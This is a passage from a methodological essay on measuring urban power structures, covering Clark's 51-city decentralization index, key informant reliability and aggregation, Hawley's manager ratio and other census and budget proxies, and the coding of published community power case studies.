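The urban renewal result has another weakness, because renewal is one of the four issues in the index. A large program creates participants: a renewal agency, merchants who want the cleared land, and residents who don't want to move. A city with no program may have almost nobody to name. Spending would then raise the decentralization score, rather than decentralization raising spending. Recalculating the index from the other three issues would help test this. In the invented example, City A would have five different actors and a score of 5/3 = 1.7, and City B would have 11 and a score of 3.7. The order would not change, and if the same were true of the real cities, this objection would be much weaker.

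With 51 cities, all these estimates are imprecise. A correlation of 0.35 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.08 to 0.57, which extends from almost no relationship to a strong one. Interviewing 20 informants per city instead of eight would give a better score for each city, but the sample would still be 51 because each city counts as one case.

In NORC's next large urban study, Vanecko and his colleagues evaluated local anti-poverty agencies for the federal government. They interviewed in a probability sample of 50 cities in the winter of 1968–69 and in a second sample of 50 the following spring. They planned to test the findings from the first sample on the second, which was a better safeguard against chance findings. If a researcher tests for 40 relationships that don't exist, about two will pass the 5% test by luck. Each of those has one chance in 40 of passing again in the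 same direction in a fresh sample. Splitting Clark's 51 cities in half would have been a poor substitute, because with 25 cities a correlation must reach about 0.40 to be significant.

### What the index misses

The index gives every actor the same weight. In City B, the mayor's side might have won on urban renewal, the election and the anti-poverty program, leaving only air pollution to the health department. In City A, a different actor might have prevailed on each issue: the Chamber of Commerce on renewal, the newspaper in the election, the steel company on pollution and the mayor on poverty. To take account of this, a researcher could use the answers about whose views prevailed to calculate an effective number of winners:

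effective number of winners = 1 / (sum of the squared shares of issues won)

City B's score is 1 / (0.75² + 0.25²) = 1.6, and City A's is 1 / (4 × 0.25²) = 4. City A is therefore more decentralized when we count winners, although City B is more decentralized when we count participants. Four issues are far too few to say which description is better, but a reader would want to know that they differ.

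Weighting the actors by their wins still leaves out their relations with one another. *Measuring the Concentration of Power in Political Systems* describes this as a general problem in comparative work, where scholars had no manageable way to compare diagrams of who has power over whom except by describing them in words. Aiken and Alford thought a city's capacity to act depended on how many "centers of power" it had and how many of them had dealt with each other before. In their example, two cities each have ten centers, which makes 45 possible pairs. In one city 35 pairs have long-standing relations, and in the other only 15 do. Clark's index could give both cities the same score. But if an issue involved four centers chosen at random, an average of 4.7 of the six pairs among them would already know how to work together in the first city, compared with two in the second.

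Asking about the same issues in every city is a further limitation. Every city elects or selects a mayor, so a question about that makes sense everywhere, but air pollution was debated in some cities and hardly discussed in others. If informants can name nobody who acted on pollution, the count for that issue is close to zero and the town looks more centralized. That may be correct if people keep quiet because they fear the local steel company, but it is wrong if the town has clean air.

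In *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), the political scientist Matthew Crenson used the NORC interviews to study why pollution became an issue in some cities and not in others. He found that it was less likely to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power. His comparison of cities was a way to study the power to keep a subject off the agenda, which critics of Bachrach and Baratz had doubted anyone could do.

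A researcher could also test how much the results depend on these four issues. Clark's archive record also lists interview material on race relations, health, education, and industrial and economic development. If the answers are full enough, the researcher could calculate the index for each of the 70 possible sets of four issues from the eight and see how often the cities' rankings change. If a city ranked tenth on one set and fortieth on another, no single score would describe how decentralized it is.

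Interviewers who work from a fixed questionnaire also can't follow up on what they hear. A researcher who spends a year in a city may learn that the Chamber of Commerce president takes instructions from the bank. Survey interviewers will record the two as separate actors unless an informant volunteers the connection. This makes the city look more decentralized than it is, probably most often where a small group controls many organizations.

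### Adding years, cities and questions

Researchers kept using the sample after the study of community power ended. They sent several mail questionnaires to policymakers, administrators and informants in the same cities and, according to the 1984 manual, added newer figures from federal agencies and municipal associations. Clark's *The Fiscal Austerity and Urban Innovation Project* reports that the sample had grown to 62 cities with 17 years of data, and that several hundred articles and books had used it. Keeping the same cities let researchers study change within each one. For example, they could test whether a city's spending rose after it became more decentralized. Such a rise is better evidence that decentralization affects spending than a difference between cities in a single year.

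The questions shifted from power to money. Bova and Worley's bibliography includes papers by Clark and his colleagues on Irish patronage, citizens' budget preferences, municipal accounting, and whether other cities were heading for a fiscal crisis like New York's. *City Money*, a 1983 book by Clark and Lorna Ferguson, deals mainly with fiscal strain and cutbacks, and has an appendix on the history of the sample.

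The sample also led to a much larger survey. In 1982 Clark, Richard Bingham and Brett Hawkins planned to ask how the 62 cities were adapting to austerity, and sent colleagues a memo inviting suggestions. So many people offered to survey nearby cities at their own expense that 26 American teams pooled their results. They surveyed the mayor, the chair of the council's finance committee and the chief administrative officer in each of the nearly 1,000 cities with more than 25,000 people. The teams did most of the work in the winter and spring of 1983, by mail with telephone follow-ups. Teams in about 35 other countries began similar studies.

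Covering every city removes the sampling problem, and with nearly 1,000 cities a correlation as small as 0.07 can be distinguished from chance if most officials reply. But the teams could not ask the 1967 questions on that scale. Officials instead rated the activity and impact of 20 participants on a printed list, including city employees, business groups, the local media and the elderly, rather than naming whoever took part in a decision. They also gave their views on spending in 13 policy areas. The ratings show differences in influence that Clark's original index ignored, and every city has the same list. But a family or company that dominates one city can appear only as part of "business groups". All three respondents in each city worked in city government, so the survey had no banker, editor or union leader to contradict them.

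## Using a few informants in place of a full study

The 1967 survey of 51 cities relied on key informants, people whose posts give them knowledge of the whole city. Researchers who use key informants accept second-hand reports in order to cover many more places. Hunter questioned at least 75 people in Atlanta, and at that rate 51 cities would take 3,825 interviews. With eight to twelve informants per city, the total is 408 to 612.

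Using a few informants probably saves more interviews when it replaces a decisional study. If each of the 39 decisions in Syracuse took ten interviews, that one city would need 390, almost as many as the 408 needed to interview eight informants in each of 51 cities.

Practical guides agree that the approach is cheap but seldom give a price. Brennan (2006), in *IFAS Community Development*, calls the reputational approach fairly inexpensive. CNXUS's *What Are Key Informant Interviews?* recommends 15 to 35 loosely structured interviews and calls them inexpensive and simple. It also warns against using them when a study needs quantitative data, which Clark wanted from his informants.

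### Choosing the informants

Anthropologists had long depended on key informants, but Tremblay complained in *The Key Informant Technique* (1957) that few had explained how to plan such work. The main choice is whether to pick people for their positions or for their knowledge. NORC's interviewers spoke to people in the same positions in every city. Brennan, writing for Florida's extension service, looks for residents who know local life, history and major events, and suggests finding them in the media, government, business and nonprofit organizations.

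Choosing informants by the position they hold is easier to repeat, and it keeps the researcher's contacts from determining the panel. But a bank president who arrived last year may know less about the city than a retired reporter. Researchers can compromise by fixing the positions in advance and asking each informant how long they have lived in the city and which issues they dealt with directly.

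An informant's job may also affect the answers. Northrip, Chen and Marsh (2008), in *Vocational Bias*, examined this possibility with 21 interviews from an assessment of children's needs in an urban community. That is a small sample for this purpose, because dividing it evenly among three kinds of job would leave only seven people in each. In a power study, a banker who attends redevelopment meetings will tend to name the people he sees there. Drawing informants from several fields helps, but it helps less if the banker, the publisher and the president of the Chamber of Commerce see one another regularly.

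Researchers also have to decide whether to ask informants for facts, as Clark mostly did, or for general judgements of influence. They can check factual answers in newspapers, but factual questions cover only the events they thought to ask about.

### Random error and shared bias

If informants make independent mistakes, averaging their answers cancels much of the error. Let r be the reliability of one informant's report, which is also the correlation between two informants' reports across cities. The average of n informants then has

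reliability = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

| Informants per city | Reliability if r = 0.15 | Reliability if r = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| 12 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 0.78 | 0.90 |

Even rather poor informants can therefore produce a usable score together, but the gains from adding more informants shrink quickly. With r at 0.30, going from eight informants to twelve in 51 cities takes 204 more interviews and raises reliability by only about 0.06.

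Averaging doesn't remove a mistake that all the informants in a city share, such as crediting the mayor with everything because the local newspaper does. To see how much this could matter, suppose individual reports have a variance of 100 across all cities. Real differences between cities account for 20, biases that everyone in a city shares account for 10, and each informant's own errors account for 70. For the average of n informants,

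variance = 20 + 10 + 70 / n

| Informants per city | Reliability | Share of variance due to real differences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 20% |
| 8 | 0.77 | 52% |
| 12 | 0.84 | 56% |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 67% |

The reliabilities are the same as before, because two informants who share a bias agree just as well as two who are right. With an unlimited panel, reliability would be perfect and a third of the differences between cities would still be spurious. (A bias that was the same in every city would do less harm. It could make all the cities look too centralized, but it wouldn't change their order.)

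Weiss (1994), in *Identifying Sources of Error in Informant Reports*, reviews a statistical technique for separating informants' reports about an organization into the trait being measured, each informant's bias and the peculiarities of each question. The technique can identify a banker who rates business too highly on every question, but not an error that the whole panel makes, because that would look like part of the trait. To detect a shared error, the researcher needs people with different sources of information, or documents.

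### How accurate are informants?

Michael Houston and Seymour Sudman published a methodological assessment of key informants in 1975, but few researchers followed it up. Krannich and Humphrey (1986) wrote in *Using Key Informant Data in Comparative Community Research* that researchers had still not widely discussed the validity and reliability of such data, and that hardly any had compared ways of selecting informants. Their own study of how small urban places mobilized for growth produced mixed evidence on whether several informants per community give reliable and valid data.

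Research on memory is more discouraging. Bernard et al. (1984), in *The Problem of Informant Accuracy*, reviewed studies of how well people recall child care, visits for health care, and communication with others. They warned that the results together "can be very depressing to the behavioral scientist who relies on recall". Communication is the most relevant of the three because informants in a power study must remember who approached whom. They must also report on other people's dealings, which they may never have witnessed.

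Relying on the top leader alone seems especially risky. *An empirical assessment of key informant approaches in quantitative organizational research* compares top managers' views of their organizations with those of the entire workforce in two case studies. Groups of informants, with or without management responsibility, gave more accurate assessments than single top managers. A study of a city's power structure has the same weakness if the researcher interviews only the mayor.

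There is also evidence that informants can share a bias, which averaging their answers does not remove. McKenna, Iwasaki and colleagues (2011), in *Key informants and community members in community-based participatory research*, compared the two groups' views on health issues and concluded that depending too much on key informants misrepresents residents' views. A larger panel of clinic directors would not have solved this. The problem matters less for studies of who took part in decisions, since residents may know less about that than informants do, but it is serious for any study that relies on leaders to report what the public wants.

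### Combining conflicting answers

When several informants answer the same yes-or-no question, the researcher needs a rule for combining their answers into one. Schwartz, Bridger and Hyman (2001) tested four rules in *A Validity Assessment of Aggregation Methods for Multiple Key Informant Survey Data*. "Modal yes" and "modal no" follow the most common answer, "any yes" records a yes if at least one informant says yes, and the fourth rule is "partial yes". The "any yes" and "partial yes" rules classified more communities correctly than the two modal rules.

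Many local events are known to only a few people, so relying on one informant's report can make sense, even though a majority is usually safer. Suppose each of eight informants has a 40% chance of reporting an event that happened and a 2% chance of reporting one that didn't.

| Informants who must say yes | Real events recorded | False events recorded |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 98% | 15% |
| At least two | 89% | 1% |
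| At least five | 17% | almost none |

A majority rule would miss most of what happened. Requiring two reports seems the best of the three rules, but that depends on how often informants guess. If they wrongly said yes 20% of the time, the "any yes" rule would record 83% of the events that never took place.

Researchers who use ratings also have to decide whose answers should count for more. Van Bruggen, Lilien and Kacker, in *Informants in Organizational Marketing Research*, found that when informants disagree, it is better to weight them by their confidence or competence than by the answers themselves, for example by giving less weight to whoever is furthest from the rest. In a city, the informant who differs from the others may be the only one who attended the meeting.

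### More informants or more cities?

Researchers with a fixed number of interviews can spread them over more cities or concentrate them in fewer. Suppose the true correlation between decentralization and spending is 0.40, one informant's report has a reliability of 0.30, and there is money for 408 interviews. Adding cities lowers the correlation needed for significance at the 5% level, but unreliability in the decentralization score lowers the correlation they can expect to observe.

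| Design | Reliability of each city's score | Expected correlation | Correlation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 cities, 8 informants each | 0.77 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| 102 cities, 4 informants each | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| 204 cities, 2 informants each | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| 408 cities, 1 informant each | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.10 |

Using one informant per city is the most powerful design for finding a relationship across cities, although it gives the worst description of any single city. It has two serious practical drawbacks. Starting work in a new city costs more than adding an interview in an old one, and the researcher has no second informant to help catch the first one's mistakes. Two to four informants per city may be a reasonable compromise for testing a relationship, but not if the researcher also wants to rank the cities.

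### Surveying officials about interest groups

The political scientist Sarah Anzia has revived this kind of research on a large scale. In the Niskanen Center's *How Rich White Residents and Interest Groups Rule Local Politics* (2020), she says the community power debate "sort of killed the study of interest groups", partly because nobody resolved the problem of power that keeps issues off the agenda. Her City Interest Groups Survey, the main source for *Local Interests* (2022), collected responses from elected officials in 515 American municipalities.

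Anzia found that the most active groups were usually chambers of commerce, real estate developers, neighborhood associations, police unions and firefighter unions. Small towns had few active groups, and the chamber of commerce stood out among them. Larger cities had more, but these weren't necessarily rivals, because a chamber of commerce seldom fights a police union. A count of active groups could make power look more contested than it is.

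She also compared the officials' reports with what the cities did. Where police unions were more active, cities spent more on police salaries and were less likely to have deployed body cameras by 2016. Where chambers of commerce were more active, cities reviewed housing proposals faster and relied more on business tax incentives. These patterns would be unlikely if the officials had answered carelessly. But the patterns don't establish that the groups caused the policies. A large police budget may give a union more to defend, and an official who has just been through a pay dispute may remember the union as more active than it was.

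Surveys of officials often get few responses. *Effectively communicating with local policymakers* reports that 331 of the 7,950 local policymakers invited to a survey completed it, a response rate it describes as similar to those of other national surveys of local officials. At that rate, a researcher would have to invite about 190 officials in one city to get eight responses, and few cities have that many officials.

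### Asking only the mayor

The Menino Survey of Mayors interviews one person per city, the mayor. Boston University's *New Survey Examines Mayors’ Views on Housing, Policy Solutions, and Political Constraints* (2026) reports on interviews in the summer of 2025 with 115 mayors from 37 states, all from cities with more than 75,000 people. One mayor per city is ideal for finding out what mayors think, but the mayor is a key informant only when the question is about the city.

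Some of the questions are close to those in a decisional study. The interviewers asked each mayor to recall a housing project that was feasible and beneficial but never went ahead. About 40% gave financing as the main reason, 25% public opposition, and 15% permitting or regulation. This is a useful way to learn about failed projects, which are easy to miss in official records. But a mayor may prefer to blame the banks rather than the planning department, and the developer might give a different account.

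Party differences show why relying on a single informant is a problem. Of the Democratic mayors, 41% called zoning and permitting major causes of high housing costs, compared with 5% of Republicans. Their cities may differ, or the mayors may interpret similar conditions differently. Asking the planning director and a builder in each city the same question would help distinguish between these explanations.

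Mayors' answers are more persuasive when they are unflattering, because politicians have little reason to invent them. According to Route Fifty (2019), 60% of the 115 leaders in the 2017 survey said a "small group with strong views" influenced them more than majority opinion did. This is good evidence that organized minorities matter, but it doesn't show who those minorities are or whether mayors give them what they want.

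### Reconciling expert ratings statistically

The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) has the same problem with countries. It asks experts to rate political conditions on scales with a few levels, and their ratings often differ. Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026), in *The V–Dem Measurement Model*, describe the statistical model that combines ratings from a pool of more than 4,200 experts. It allows for experts who have different standards and for experts who are less reliable than others. In simplified form,

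P(expert r rates case i above level k) = Φ(βᵣ × zᵢ − γᵣₖ)

Here zᵢ is the true level of the thing being rated, βᵣ is the expert's reliability, and γᵣₖ is how strict the expert is about giving a rating above level k. Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal curve.

Suppose a city's true level of business influence is 1, and two equally reliable raters (β = 1) decide whether to call it "high". A lenient rater with γ = 0.5 calls it high with probability Φ(0.5), or 69%. A strict rater with γ = 1.5 does so with probability Φ(−0.5), or 31%. They will often disagree even though they see the city the same way. A plain average of ratings would depend on which raters the researcher hired, but the model can correct for strictness with enough information.

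If a strict rater and a lenient one both rate several of the same places, researchers can see how their standards differ. But informants in a city study usually rate only their own city, so low ratings of business influence could mean either that the panel is strict or that business has little influence there. Researchers could separate the two by also asking every informant to rate the same few short descriptions of imaginary cities.

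The model also estimates each expert's reliability largely from how well their ratings fit everyone else's. This works when errors are independent. When most of the panel shares a mistake, the model may give the least weight to the one person who is right. Weighting experts by confidence and competence, as Van Bruggen and colleagues prefer, would partly avoid this problem.

Another advantage of the V-Dem approach is that it gives each score a margin of error. When the intervals around two scores don't overlap, V-Dem is confident that the difference is not due to measurement error. Under this rule, scores from the usual eight informants would separate few cities. If the informants' average has a reliability of 0.77 and the scores follow a normal curve, the 95% intervals would overlap for about four in five pairs of cities. Testing each difference directly is less strict, but it would still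 fail to separate about two thirds of the pairs.

Changes in the panel can also alter the scores. V-Dem's *Download the data* warns against comparing index values from different versions of its dataset, because experts leave, new ones join, and those who remain may revise their ratings of past years. A city project that replaced the newspaper editor and party chairs on its panel between surveys would need to interview some of the original informants again before treating a different score as evidence that the city had changed.

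V-Dem's experts don't record the facts behind their scores, which makes disagreements hard to resolve. Maerz, at the University of Melbourne, has proposed using language models to assemble referenced background information for each country, year and indicator, which the experts would then verify before ranking the cases. The pilot compares the results with V-Dem's existing human ratings. Agreement would be encouraging, but it couldn't rule out mistakes that the experts share with the models' sources. In a city study, researchers could ask each informant to name the meeting or document behind an answer, and then check it.

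## Reading power from census and spending figures

In the 1960s, 676 American cities had more than 25,000 people. Interviewing eight informants in each would have taken 5,408 interviews. The census already had figures on all of these cities, going back decades for most of them. Researchers can still look up what work a city's residents did in 1920, even though they can no longer interview informants from that year. A proxy is a figure like this, collected for another purpose, that a researcher uses in place of a direct measure of power. Proxies take little work to gather and are available for every city, but researchers who use them have to assume a connection with power that they haven't observed.

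### Hawley's ratio

The sociologist Amos Hawley proposed the best-known proxy in *Community Power and Urban Renewal Success* (1963). It uses the census count of managers, proprietors and officials:

MPO ratio = managers, proprietors and officials / employed labor force

Suppose a hypothetical city has 40,000 employed residents, 3,600 of them managers, proprietors or officials. Its ratio is 3,600 / 40,000 = 9%, or about ten other workers for each manager. A city of the same size with 4,800 managers has a ratio of 12%, or about seven other workers for each.

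Hawley took a low ratio as a sign of concentrated power. His reasoning, as Hartling (1974), in *Structural Correlates of Community Innovation*, describes it, comes down to five steps:

1. Power is a city's ability to mobilize its people and resources, and it belongs to the city as a system, not to individuals.
2. People exercise this power by managing the city's organizations.
3. If a city has few managers for its workforce, power is in few hands.
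4. A city can act together more easily when power is in few hands.
5. Carrying out urban renewal is an example of acting together.

The federal urban renewal program "helped cities clear areas for redevelopment" (Collins and Shester 2011, *Slum Clearance and Urban Renewal in the United States*). It also supported rehabilitation, planning and the enforcement of building codes. Hawley counted cities as most successful if they had completed a project or had one under way, less successful if they had withdrawn, and least successful if they had never entered the program. As he expected, cities with lower ratios were more successful.

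This result tests all five steps together. It supports Hawley's reading of the ratio only if nothing else explains why cities with few managers did well at urban renewal. He also hadn't checked the ratio against cities where researchers had studied the leaders directly.

The weakest step seems to be inferring from a small number of managers that few people hold power. The ratio counts a grocer the same as the head of a steel company. It would be 9% whether the 3,600 managers in the example each owned a shop or all worked for three companies.

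The ratio also depends on local industry. Suppose half the city's workers are in factories, where 5% are managers, and half are in shops and offices, where 13% are. That gives 1,000 + 2,600 = 3,600 managers among 40,000 workers, or 9%. If a factory with 10,000 workers closes, the ratio rises to 3,100 / 30,000 = 10.3%. Power may have become more dispersed if the factory's managers used to run the city, but the ratio would rise just as much if they had never taken an interest in local affairs.

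### Need, commuters and education

Bruce Straits raised several of these doubts in a 1965 reply. He noted that the ratio leaves out managers who work in the city but live outside it. If 600 of the 3,600 managers moved to the suburbs and kept their jobs, the ratio would fall to 3,000 / 39,400 = 7.6%, and the city would look more centralized because of where its managers lived.

Hawley had reported that the ratio was largely independent of city size. Straits counted this against the ratio because other researchers had found locally based, concentrated power mostly in small cities, so a good measure of concentration should have varied with size.

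Straits also reanalyzed Hawley's data. He scored each city from zero, if it had never entered the urban renewal program, to ten, if it had completed it. Scores in between depended on how long the city had been involved. He then added measures of how much a city needed renewal, such as the age and condition of its housing. These correlated moderately with the ratio, so he suggested that need might be related to both the ratio and success in renewal. Cities with few managers may have rebuilt more because they had more worn-out housing.

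Education is another possible explanation. Crain and Rosenthal studied 308 cities that had some involvement in urban renewal by 1962, and found that renewal was less successful where more adults had four years of college. They argued that educated residents are better at organizing against a controversial project, and that officials who expect opposition prefer to stay neutral. They considered their result consistent with Hawley's, but if managers tend to be well educated, it could also explain his result without concentrated power. Aiken and Alford objected that Crain and Rosenthal had no data on whether educated residents took part more, and that turnout at local elections was lower in better-educated cities.

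Hartling adds that Hawley and Straits combined three achievements: deciding to apply for federal money, getting it, and carrying out the project. A city that never applied and a city that applied and was refused both count as "never entered". Concentrated power might help a city push through demolition but have no effect on whether the federal government approves its application.

### Checking the ratio against studies of power

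Ten years after Hawley's article, Williams tested the ratio in *The Ecological Approach in Measuring Community Power Concentration* (1973) by calculating it for three groups of communities whose power structures other researchers had already studied by the reputational or decisional method. The ratios were higher where power was concentrated, the opposite of what Hawley had predicted. Williams suggested this might be because the ratio was connected with social stratification and the type of political organization. The relationship was also weak, so he concluded that the ratio was not a valid indicator.

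The case studies he used as a standard had their own faults, and studies using different methods often disagreed. Random errors in classifying the communities would tend to hide a relationship between the ratio and concentration, but they do not explain well why the relationship was reversed in comparisons covering three groups.

Aiken and Alford had already suggested in 1968 that Hawley had his theory backwards. In Hawley's data, low ratios were typical of older cities, northeastern cities, manufacturing cities, and cities with large plants, less-educated residents or a mayor-council government. They thought such cities had many centers of power (organizations or coalitions that act together on a range of issues) and that these centers had long experience of dealing with one another. If so, Hawley's result agrees with Clark's finding that decentralized cities spent more on urban renewal.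 But the ratio explained so little of the variation in Williams's communities that a low ratio is poor evidence for either kind of power structure.

### Age and size as substitutes

In their study of 676 cities, Aiken and Alford used a city's population as a rough proxy for how many centers of power it had, and its age as a proxy for how well the people in different centers knew one another. They counted a city's age from the census year in which it reached 10,000 people. The outcome was the federal anti-poverty money each city had obtained by June 1966, which averaged $3.62 per resident and ranged from nothing to $48.02.

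The money a city obtained per resident correlated at 0.48 with its age and at 0.37 with its size. Because older cities also tend to be larger, the researchers recalculated each correlation with the other characteristic held constant, and it fell to 0.35 for age and 0.16 for size. Regional differences don't explain the pattern, since older and larger cities obtained more within each of the four regions.

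Age and size together explained more of the variation in funding (24.7%) than six measures of need (19.3%), racial, ethnic and religious mix (15.7%), the number of city employees per resident (11%) or the form of government (5.4%). These groups of characteristics overlap a great deal, and age and size added only 4.7 percentage points to what the other four explained together.

Aiken and Alford interpreted the remaining 4.7 points as the effect of centers of power and the ties among them, which they had not measured directly. But any other factor that goes with a city's age or size, and that the other variables miss, would produce the same remainder. Older cities might have had poverty that the census figures missed, or officials with more practice at filling in federal applications. Aiken and Alford doubted that unmeasured need was the answer, though they allowed that some other theory might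 fit better. Hawley's ratio has the same problem. The figures predict funding quite well, but only fieldwork in some of the cities could show that the organization of power is the reason.

Aiken and Alford (1970), in *Community structure and innovation*, returned to urban renewal with a study of 581 cities. They measured a city's success by whether it had a program, how long it took to enter after the 1949 federal law, how long it took after its state allowed it to, and how many dollars per resident the program reserved for it. They tested several theories, and some of the clearest results contradicted the predictions. Cities with managers, nonpartisan and at-large elections, and small councils did worse, contrary to the theory that centralized governments like these help a city to act. Older and larger cities, which bureaucracy was expected to hold back, did better, perhaps because they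 needed renewal more.

These relationships may not apply to other programs. Hartling compared cities that applied to the Model Cities Program, a broader federal effort begun in 1966, with cities of similar size that did not apply. Poverty and social diversity were related to applying only in cities of 25,000 to 49,999 people, and the form of government was mostly unrelated to applying, whatever the city's size. A researcher who took any of these characteristics as a sign of a city's capacity to act would therefore have reached different conclusions about the same cities depending on the program studied.

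### What a city budget can show

Policy outputs, such as spending, taxes and regulations, are the other main kind of proxy. Researchers reason backwards from them, inferring that business probably has power if a city's policies consistently favor it. Outputs are an appealing measure because residents live with them, but the same budget can have several causes.

Hajnal and Trounstine assembled data on 7,174 cities in four years between 1986 and 2001. The average city divided its spending like this:

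| Kind of spending | What it includes | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|
| Redistributive | Welfare, housing, hospitals, health, education | 9.6% |
| Developmental | Highways, streets, transportation, airports | 12.4% |
| Allocational | Police, fire, parks, sewerage, solid waste | 31% |
| Other | Administration, courts, interest, unclassified items | 47% |

Welfare alone received less than 0.5%. This figure fits at least four explanations, so it does not by itself show that business runs American cities. Cities may fear that higher taxes will drive away firms and wealthy residents. Voters may oppose welfare spending. Poverty may be low, so there is little need for welfare. Or a higher level of government may be responsible for it, leaving the city little to decide. State and federal governments also supply about a quarter of local revenue, much of it for specified purposes.

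States seem to have considerable influence on redistributive spending, so a low welfare budget may reflect state policy more than the power of the city's bankers. The standard deviation of redistributive spending is 17.4 percentage points across all cities, but averages only 10.2 points among cities in the same state. Hajnal and Trounstine describe the fall within states as small, which is fair for developmental spending, where the figures are 9.4 and 8.0, but not for redistribution.

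To separate the four explanations, the researchers put measures of all of them into the same statistical model: economic competition and revenue, political leanings, local needs, and institutions. Earlier writers had often tested only their favorite explanation. Paul Peterson, who argued that economic competition constrains cities, left out political factors, and Dahl left out potentially important economic ones. In the combined model, all four helped explain spending. For example, more Democratic places spent larger shares on redistribution and on basic services such as police and sewerage.

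This is strong evidence against any single explanation of city budgets, but only indirect evidence about who has power. None of the measures records what local business leaders did. If the president of the Chamber of Commerce persuades a mayor to cut the housing budget, the data look the same as if the mayor made the cut unprompted to keep firms from leaving. The main measure of residents' views is also a proxy, the Democratic share of the presidential vote in the surrounding county, so a liberal city in a conservative county will look more conservative than it is.

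### Comparing policy with public opinion

Chris Tausanovitch and Christopher Warshaw improved on this in *Representation in Municipal Government* (2014) by estimating residents' political views in every American city and town with more than 20,000 people. A national survey includes only a handful of people from most of these places. Researchers can address this by combining surveys, estimating the views of each type of resident in each place, and weighting each estimate by that type's share of the place's census population. Suppose estimated support for a policy is 60% among a city's renters and 40% among its homeowners, and 30% of residents rent. Estimated support across the city is then 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 40% = 46%.

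They found that cities with more liberal residents had more liberal policies across a range of areas. Having an elected mayor, partisan elections or at-large elections made little consistent difference to how closely a city's policies followed residents' opinions. Comparing policies with opinions gives better evidence of the public's influence than a budget alone, because it takes into account what residents want.

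Policies can follow differences in opinion between cities without matching what residents want in any of them. If residents want to spend $300 per person on housing in one city and $100 in another, and the cities spend $150 and $50, spending is proportional to what residents want, but both cities spend only half that amount.

The average resident's view also hides disagreements between groups. Suppose affluent and poor residents agree on 80 of 100 issues, and the city always does what the affluent want. The poor get their way on those 80 issues, which looks like good representation, but they lose on the other 20, which are the only issues that help show whose views count.

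In *Hometown Inequality* (2020), Brian Schaffner, Jesse Rhodes and Raymond La Raja found that local officials represented the views of white and affluent residents better than those of nonwhite and poorer residents, and that policy was closer to what the better-represented groups wanted. The inequalities were greatest in suburbs and small towns, which casts doubt on the assumption that small governments are responsive to their residents.

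Such a pattern shows who benefits but not how they come to benefit. Many officials may be affluent and act on their own opinions, in which case affluent residents get what they want without influencing anybody. Schumaker could investigate this in Lawrence because he interviewed people about each of his 29 issues, but nobody can do that in thousands of cities.

### Testing a proxy before using it

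Before researchers rely on any stand-in for power, whether a census ratio, a budget share or a count of automated decisions, they should compare it with direct studies. They could begin with about 30 cities where fieldworkers have used several methods, and state in advance whether the figure should rise or fall as power becomes more concentrated. Hawley's ratio would have failed this test simply because it moved in the wrong direction.

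The size of the correlation also matters. If the proxy and the direct measure both follow a normal curve and correlate at 0.3, the proxy will put two randomly chosen cities in the right order about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A correlation of 0.6 raises this to about 70%, and 0.8 to about 80%. With only 30 cities, an observed correlation of 0.6 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.31 to 0.79, so the proxy could still be ordering pairs correctly only about 60% of the time.

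Next, the researchers should check whether the proxy still predicts the direct measure among cities of similar size, industry and income. If it doesn't, it probably only measures those characteristics. They should then repeat the comparison in cities they haven't used before. If they want to study change, they should also repeat it in another decade, because a count of managers, for example, means something different once many employees have the title without directing anyone.

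## Explaining why power is more centralized in some cities

To find out which features of a city are associated with centralized power, researchers need a score for each city based on a study of its leaders. Some have coded cities from published case studies. Others have asked the same questions across a planned sample, as Clark did in 51 cities.

### Coding published case studies

Walton's 1966 review covers 33 studies of 55 communities, and he published a further survey in 1970. He sorted the power structures into the four types that Aiken also used. A pyramidal structure has one cohesive group of leaders, a factional structure has at least two lasting groups that compete, a coalitional structure has leaders who change with the issue, and an amorphous structure has no persistent pattern. He also recorded each study's method, the original researcher's discipline, and features of the community.

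Researchers who used the reputational method were more likely to report a pyramidal power structure, while those who used the decisional method more often found factions or shifting coalitions. Sociologists tended to use the reputational method, and political scientists the decisional one.

Rice relays Blankenship's explanation, in which each side blames the other's procedure. Pluralists complained that reputational researchers assumed a structure from the start, limited how many people informants could nominate, and talked mostly to businessmen. Their opponents replied that anyone who studies processes instead of structures will fail to find a structure. These complaints are plausible and could both be true.

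But the pattern could also arise without bias if researchers used different methods in different kinds of city. Suppose 60% of small cities and 30% of large ones really are pyramidal, and both methods always classify a city correctly. Sociologists mostly study small cities, and political scientists mostly study large ones. In this invented example, each cell shows how many studies report a pyramid.

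| Method | Small cities | Large cities | All cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputational | 24 of 40 | 3 of 10 | 27 of 50 (54%) |
| Decisional | 6 of 10 | 12 of 40 | 18 of 50 (36%) |

The methods differ by 18 percentage points overall, although they give the same results among cities of the same size. A reviewer could also make the reverse mistake and attribute to city size a difference caused by method. If only the method mattered, with pyramids in 60% of reputational studies and 30% of decisional ones, small cities would look more pyramidal than large ones by the same 18 points. A reviewer has to compare methods within each size group, but 55 communities provide few cases for some combinations of method and size.

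Claire Gilbert's 1967 secondary analysis uses data from 166 communities, three times as many as Walton's first review, so it gives more room for comparing communities. Gilbert was also interested in trends over time, which are hard to identify from case studies because research methods also change. The decisional method became popular only around 1960, so a collection of studies could seem to show power becoming more dispersed when only the method had changed.

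### Can anyone code a case study reliably?

In 1974 Michael Nelson questioned the validity of these secondary analyses. The concern is reasonable because the coder has usually never worked in the city and depends on what the original author chose to report.

Atlanta, for example, is hard to code. One reader of Hunter's book might code the city as pyramidal, while another who noticed the specialized crowds of leaders he described might code it as coalitional. Jennings's later study is no easier to code, because Rice and Domhoff disagree about what it found.

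Reviewers can measure this problem by having two people code every study separately. Suppose both coders call 40% of the cities pyramidal and put 20% in each of the other three types. They would agree on 28% of cities by chance (0.4² + 3 × 0.2²). If they actually agree on 60%, then

agreement beyond chance = (0.60 − 0.28) / (1 − 0.28) = 0.44

That is a weak basis for deciding what makes a city pyramidal. If the coders' mistakes were random, they would mostly hide real relationships. Mistakes that follow the author's vocabulary are worse, because they can create a false relationship between method and conclusion. If Presthus was right that sociologists and political scientists gave similar findings different names, a coder who trusts the labels will classify similar cities as different.

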